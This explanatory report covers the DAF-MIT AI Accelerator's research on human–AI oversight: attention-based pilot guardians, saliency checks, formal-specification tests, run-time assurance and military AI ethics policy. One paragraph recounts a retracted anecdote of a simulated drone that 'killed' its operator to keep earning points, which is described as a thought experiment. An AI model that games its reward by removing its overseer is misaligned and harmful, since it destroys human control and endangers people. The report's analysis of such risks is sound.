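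The system then reduces each map to one point, its weighted centre. Suppose a map has a spot of weight 3 at position 10 and a spot of weight 1 at position 50. Its centre is (3 × 10 + 1 × 50) / 4 = 20. If the pilot is looking at position 70, the distance is 50, which exceeds a threshold of 30, so the guardian intervenes. The paper's printed formula has the inequality reversed, but its text and results follow this rule. A single centre can mislead if the map has several bright spots, because it may fall between them. Yin and colleagues chose a CfC partly because its map concentrated on the next waypoint, while an LSTM's had many bright spots.

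Finally, the system chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_pilot‖ + I · ‖u − u_guardian‖

over the next few moments, subject to limits on the aircraft's state. Each term has its own weight. I is 0 while the two centres are close, so the pilot's command goes through unchanged, and 1 when they are far apart. If the pilot commands a turn of 10 degrees and the guardian 2, squared penalties with weights of 1 and 3 give a compromise of (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4 degrees. In the simulator tests, however, the guardian took over completely when it intervened.

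Six people without training in the task flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. They crashed in 46% of unassisted flights and 23% of assisted ones. The average reward, which came mostly from reaching waypoints, rose from 0.31 to 0.49.

Six people also flew a real quadrotor to a camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without. With the guardian, the average maximum speed was about 29% lower and the largest deviation from a straight path was about 17% smaller. The difference in speed is statistically clear, but the difference in deviation is borderline (p = 0.05). Yin and colleagues treat both as signs of lower risk but do not report fewer collisions. In part of this test, they replaced the pilot's gaze with the attention map of a network trained to imitate one pilot, so the results depend less on eye tracking than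 the simulator results do.

The experiments show that the guardian helped beginners, but not that it helped because it compared attention, since Yin and colleagues tested assisted flights only against unassisted ones. A guardian that took over at random, or whenever its command differed from the pilot's, might also have reduced crashes just by flying part of the way. The researchers recruited untrained people because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot, so its value to a skilled crew is unknown.

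The rule can also let a dangerous command through, because the guardian does not check the pilot's command when both attend to the same place. Conversely, the guardian may take over by mistake when a pilot looks away because she has noticed a hazard that the network missed. MIT News described the system as picking up early signs of risk, but neither experiment measured how early it reacted or how often it took over unnecessarily.

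### Checking a model's reasons

*Shared Interest* (2021), from Arvind Satyanarayan's group, makes a similar comparison after the fact to help people decide whether to trust a model. The Accelerator and a joint MIT-IBM laboratory funded it. A person marks the part of an image that should matter, a saliency method marks the part that influenced the model's answer, and the software measures the overlap. If the person marks 100 pixels, the saliency method marks 50, and 40 are in both, the model used 40% of the person's region, and 80% of what it used lay inside that region. Combining the overlap with whether the model's answer was right gives eight patterns.

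| What the model relied on | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same region as the person | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only part of the person's region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The person's region and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly something else | Sufficient context | Distractor |

A model can identify an object correctly by relying on something else in the image. One model, for instance, recognised a snowmobile by the rider's helmet. Such cases deserve particular attention because an accuracy score counts them as successes.

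In one case study, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes with a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign. The first examples were reassuring, but the software then showed a group of benign images that the model had classified correctly by relying on image artefacts found only in benign images. After seeing how many answers depended on such background details, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Using areas outside the lesion was not always a fault, though. The dermatologist was interested to see the model use the surrounding skin, because cancer cells can spread beyond a lesion's visible edge.

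In another case study, a machine-learning researcher used the software for 45 minutes to review an explanation method he had helped develop, and found wrongly annotated texts that he had not noticed before. Case studies of two people, with no comparison group, can show that the software helps find problems, but not how often it leads to better decisions. The software also needs images or texts that people have already marked. If the saliency map misrepresents the model, the overlap scores will too, a weakness that Air Guardian shares.

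Explanations can also make over-reliance worse. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), also from Satyanarayan's group but without confirmed Accelerator funding, tested this with 11 physicians and three medical students. They classified heartbeats with help from a model that was wrong on four of the 12 in each round. One display highlighted the parts of the signal that most influenced the model's prediction, and another showed similar heartbeats from the training data. A third added a tool for editing the signal to see whether the prediction changed.

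| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editing | 67% | 50% |

With highlights, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, and half of them abandoned a correct first impression to agree with the model. Seeing similar heartbeats helped because participants could compare them in medical terms and notice when the examples disagreed, but they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The study had no round without an explanation, so it cannot show whether highlights were worse than no explanation.

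### Checking a system's rules

A formal specification states exactly what a system may do, which avoids the guesswork of interpreting a heat map. In signal temporal logic, for example, G means "always", so the formula G[0,10](distance > 2) requires a robot to stay more than two units away from something for the first ten seconds. Many researchers call such formulas interpretable, but *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this kind of claim and none that had tested it on people other than its authors.

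They ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. The alternatives were that no plan could satisfy it or that some plan that satisfied it could lose. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

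Most errors came from approving specifications that allowed a loss. In a safety check, this is more dangerous than rejecting a valid specification, because it lets a faulty system through. Participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing one. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

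The participants were new to the task and faced no penalty for approving a bad specification, so trained inspectors might do better. But the specifications were simpler than most real robots would need. A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), reported 65% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Active-learning exercises, with or without feedback, made no significant difference, so they do not explain why accuracy was higher than in the 2023 experiment. The 2023 experiment was done under the same Air Force contract as the Hanabi studies, and the follow-up has no confirmed Accelerator funding, so both count as evidence from outside the Accelerator.

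Julie Shah's team plans to test its jointly refined explanations, but the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's July 2026 project list gives no results yet. Those tests will need to measure performance as well as satisfaction, because participants in the 2023 experiment preferred specifications written in English to formulas and decision trees, but the English versions did not make their judgements significantly more accurate.

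## How did the Accelerator describe responsible AI for military use?

### From "public good" to two uses

When the Accelerator began in 2019, its backers presented it as work for the "public good". In his MIT Technology Review article *The US Air Force is enlisting MIT*, Will Knight took this to mean uses relevant to the Air Force's humanitarian work and not directly connected to developing weapons. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, told the magazine that "MIT does not do weapons research" and that nobody would have to take part.

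One reason for such reassurance was that Google employees had recently objected to Project Maven, a military project in which the company helped identify objects in aerial images. Some feared that the work would eventually help aim weapons, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Knight thought that excluding weapons might prevent a similar backlash at MIT, but he was far from sure.

MIT's own announcement was less specific. MIT News gave disaster response and medical readiness as examples, and reported that the research teams would include people who work on technology policy, history and ethics. In the announcement, Zuber spoke of "service to the nation" and of advancing Air Force "mission areas". It did not include a promise to avoid weapons. The clearest assurance on that point comes from remarks to a magazine.

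In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (December 2021), Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Accelerator's Air Force director, said that the Air Force and MIT chose the research projects together and that each one needed both a military and a societal use.

The two tests can conflict. Software that finds people in heat-camera images could help rescue flood victims or help aim a missile. If its developers intend both uses, Zuber's statement excludes it because part of the work is weapons research, but Hamilton's rule allows it because it also has a civilian use. Hamilton's own example of a military use was a computer giving a pilot information that the pilot could not have worked out alone, and he did not say he wanted weapons projects.

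### The Pentagon's five principles

In February 2020, a month after the first projects started, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives their wording, which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had spent 15 months developing. The examples in the table use an imaginary program that flags military vehicles in aerial images.

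| Principle | What the Pentagon undertakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | An officer answers for acting on a wrong flag |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Testers check whether the program mistakes farm trucks for army trucks more often in one region |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design | An investigator can find out which images trained the program |
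| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life | A unit does not take a program tested only in deserts into snow |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | An operator shuts the program down when it starts flagging ambulances |

The Pentagon's five principles overlap with the Accelerator's definition of trustworthy AI, but they include an off switch and leave out privacy. They apply to everything the military does, including combat, so a targeting system could satisfy all five. They govern how military AI is built and used but don't prohibit its use in weapons.

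In May 2023 Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation that had not happened. He said a drone had earned points for destroying threats, and had "killed" its operator because the operator sometimes told it to hold fire. The story spread quickly. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reported that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the drone was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation, according to Verdict. The episode is evidence that he thought an ungovernable system was a plausible risk, but not of anything the Accelerator built or tested.

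### Lawyers, courses and a guidebook

In Technology Magazine's *USAF-MIT AI Accelerator*, a set of interviews from the Accelerator's first year, director of operations Michael Kanaan said the Accelerator's three main tasks were research, education, and leading the discussion of AI ethics and safety.

Major David Jacobs, then chief legal counsel, handled ethics alongside contracts, data rights and intellectual property. He said that every project considered ethics. His one concrete example was a two-page guide that the Accelerator had written with an Air Force research unit and the Army. It helps researchers recognise when an AI project counts as research on human subjects, as it might when a team records pilots' heart rates to train a model. Such a guide protects people who take part in experiments, but doesn't protect those whom a finished system might harm.

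The Accelerator intended its training to help users judge AI for themselves. By 2021 it offered courses for generals, squadron commanders and a small group of coders. In a DAF-MIT AI Accelerator article about one of the courses, Colonel Garry Floyd, a later director, said that "trusting AI starts with education".

*Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week workshop for 40 people, including students from the school. The participants programmed small self-driving cars and applied machine learning to flight-test problems such as spotting anomalies. Test pilots and engineers are a sensible audience because they help decide whether an aircraft is ready for use. The article does not report whether the participants became better at finding faults in AI systems. Good training might reduce people's trust in a system that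 doesn't deserve it.

The Accelerator's most detailed guidance is its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisition Guidebook* (2022), written for Air Force staff who buy AI. Fellows on the Phantom programme, which brings service members to the Accelerator for a few months, helped develop it. Hamilton calls it a starting point in the foreword, and the introduction says it is "not a formal policy document".

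Most of the guidebook is about contracts, data and funding. The ethics section takes up about one of its more than 45 pages. It reprints the Pentagon's five principles on responsible AI and six further commitments, including staff training and building ethics into the requirements for new systems. Its one example is a navigation system that warns a pilot of a collision. If the pilot cannot understand the warning, she may ignore it and crash.

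That example covers under-reliance but not over-reliance, the problem that appeared in the heartbeat study. The guidebook says that AI is sometimes wrong and that people should monitor it, but it offers no method for keeping their trust at the right level.

The chapter on testing gives more practical advice, recommending that testers be involved as early as possible and that testing continue after a system enters service. It also describes run-time assurance, in which a simple, predictable program monitors the AI and switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong. For example, if an AI pilot is not allowed to fly below 150 metres and starts to descend past that height, the simpler program takes over and levels the aircraft without having to diagnose the AI's mistake. Run-time assurance is close to what the Pentagon means by "governable", but it works only for dangers that an engineer has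 thought of and can write down as a rule.

The chapter's advice on performance measures is less thorough. It tells buyers to write measures into the contract, and its suggestions for models that sort things into categories include accuracy, precision (how many of the flagged items are correct) and recall (how many of the items that should be flagged are). None of the suggested measures directly tests fairness between groups or performance on altered inputs. Log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, comes closest to checking calibration. A model could score very well on the listed measures and still fail after a distribution shift. The chapter also defines explainability as a feature of "black-box" models, whose inner workings the user cannot see, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning.

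The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office recommends the guidebook to buyers on a resource page. That shows some official approval, but not how many buyers have used it. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and that the military services lacked their own. The guidebook is advisory, so it could help individual buyers without filling that gap.

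### Radar images

One of the earliest projects shows how the two tests differ. The project used synthetic aperture radar, which makes detailed images of the ground from radio echoes. The radar works at night and through cloud or smoke, but untrained people find the images hard to read. In the Technology Magazine interviews, Technical Sergeant Armando Cabrera described a model that learns from pairs of radar and ordinary images and then uses radar alone to produce something like a photograph. He hoped it would help in disasters such as California's wildfires.

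In its 2024 project list, the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator again described the work as useful for disaster relief, but it also named better "Automatic Target Recognition" as an aim. This is software that finds and classifies objects of military interest, such as vehicles, in sensor data. An analyst might use it only to monitor an airfield, but it can also help a commander choose what to attack, which is what worried Google's employees about Maven.

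The project easily passes Hamilton's test, because disaster relief is a real civilian use. It is harder to reconcile with the 2019 assurance, although a defender could argue that recognising a vehicle is not "directly" developing a weapon. The list describes research goals and does not show that anyone has used the model to select a target. At least one other entry also had an openly military use. A project on radio signals mentioned electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's communications.

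Technology that is safe enough for civilian use also isn't necessarily safe enough for military use. Cabrera's model estimates the photograph a camera would have captured, and it might add a vehicle that isn't there. That error could send a rescue crew down the wrong street after a flood, or kill someone if a commander relied on the picture to choose a target. The military use would need much stricter testing, even if the model were identical.

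### A cadet's application

The second case comes from the Phantom programme. In July 2026, *How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* (Wahl, 2026) reported that Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet, had tried to build a battlefield application without knowing how to code. He told chatbots, mainly Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, what he wanted, and they wrote the program. Laura Niss of Lincoln Laboratory mentored him and studied how his opinion of the chatbots changed.

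Lynch's plan included target recognition, surveillance, communications and "autonomous striking". One stated goal was to reduce collateral damage, or unintended harm to civilians and their property. Better recognition might reduce that harm if it stopped soldiers from mistaking a civilian car for a military one. Autonomous striking could increase it if it removed the person who would have noticed the mistake. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory article does not specify whether a person would have approved each strike.

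Lynch never got that far. Over three months, the chatbots' limits and a shortage of time led him to settle for a prototype that analyses tactical maps and drafts planning documents, and even that was not secure enough for its intended use. He thought the program read documents on his own computer, but it sent them to Google's Gemini model. This is a clear failure of traceability, because the person building the system did not understand where its data went, though finding the failure was a useful result. Lynch and Niss (2026) warn in their report, *From Hype to Reality*, of large gaps between the AI industry's demonstrations and what works in military operations.

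The Accelerator funded the project, according to the standard funding statement in the laboratory's article. But it was a fellow's project rather than faculty research, and Hamilton's two-use rule was about research projects that the Air Force and MIT had chosen together. The project therefore shows that a fellowship project could aim at autonomous striking, but not that MIT professors were building weapons. Its prototype read documents and was far from a weapon in service.

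*DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* (Leonard, 2026) describes five projects from March 2026 in which other fellows had less dramatic aims. Their subjects included spacecraft faults, flight-test hazards and staffing. In two of the projects, AI drafts documents and a person accepts or rejects the changes. Leonard presents human review as central to responsible use but does not report how many errors the reviewers catch, which matters because reviewers who approve nearly everything would provide little protection.

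### Should a campus do this work?

Some critics question whether a university should do military research at all, even with better testing and human review. Michael Klare (2023), a retired professor of peace and security studies, names the Accelerator in *The Pentagon’s Quest for Academic Intelligence* as a prominent example of the military's return to campus. He argues that American universities debated military research fiercely during the Vietnam War but now accept it almost without discussion. He objects particularly to serving Air Force members working on MIT's main campus. He thinks universities should disclose their military ties, including any classified research, and let staff and students debate whether their laboratories should help develop weapons.

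Klare also says that the Pentagon has long paid for advanced weapons research at Lincoln Laboratory. If he is right, Zuber's statement that "MIT does not do weapons research" can be true only of the campus. The campus and the laboratory are hard to separate in the Accelerator, where campus professors and Lincoln Laboratory engineers lead projects together.

The Accelerator's leaders answered part of this. Participation was voluntary, and Zuber considered helping the Air Force a form of national service. Kanaan pointed out that humanitarian aid is a large part of the Air Force's work, and that AI could help predict the path of fires or find people in flooded areas. The partners also release datasets and set public challenges, so outsiders can benefit from some of the research.

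These are reasons to think that the work does some good, but they don't show that MIT's staff and students had a say in accepting it, which was Klare's complaint. He may overstate the silence, since he offers no survey of campus opinion and MIT did promise to put ethics specialists on the teams. Those specialists can influence how a team does its work, but usually only after someone else has decided that the project should go ahead.

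### New wording and new policy

The Accelerator's description of itself changed somewhat by 2026. An older text, still on its Air Force site that year, gives weather modelling, training schedules and autonomy that supports human decisions as examples of its research. It ends with the hope of guiding an AI future for the Air Force "that reflects our nation's values". The 2026 version, on the Accelerator's MIT-hosted site, keeps only autonomy as an example and adds "operationally relevant solutions" and the transfer of technology to the "DoW", the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The ending still mentions national values but puts "the competitive advantage of the United States" first.

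The change is one of emphasis, since both versions have the same mission statement, which includes both competitive advantage and a commitment to ensure "the ethical use of AI technologies". By late 2026 the motto on the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator home page was "Discover—Advance—Deliver". The welcome text below it still included a commitment to address "broader societal needs", a phrase that dates from the 2019 announcement.

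National policy shifted much further on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that slows AI down unless it is in law, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The five principles of 2020 began as Pentagon policy rather than an act of Congress, so the board might be able to waive rules based on them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.

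On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The new memorandum keeps the language of responsible AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), systems in use must be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, with possibly radical effects.

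In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed. They object that the memorandum demands assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, without naming an office to provide it or funding the work. They also argue that a 30-day deadline leaves too little time to find out how a new model fails. The Accelerator's guidebook had advised bringing in testers as early as possible, but the Pentagon's testers may have no access to a commercial model until its maker releases it.
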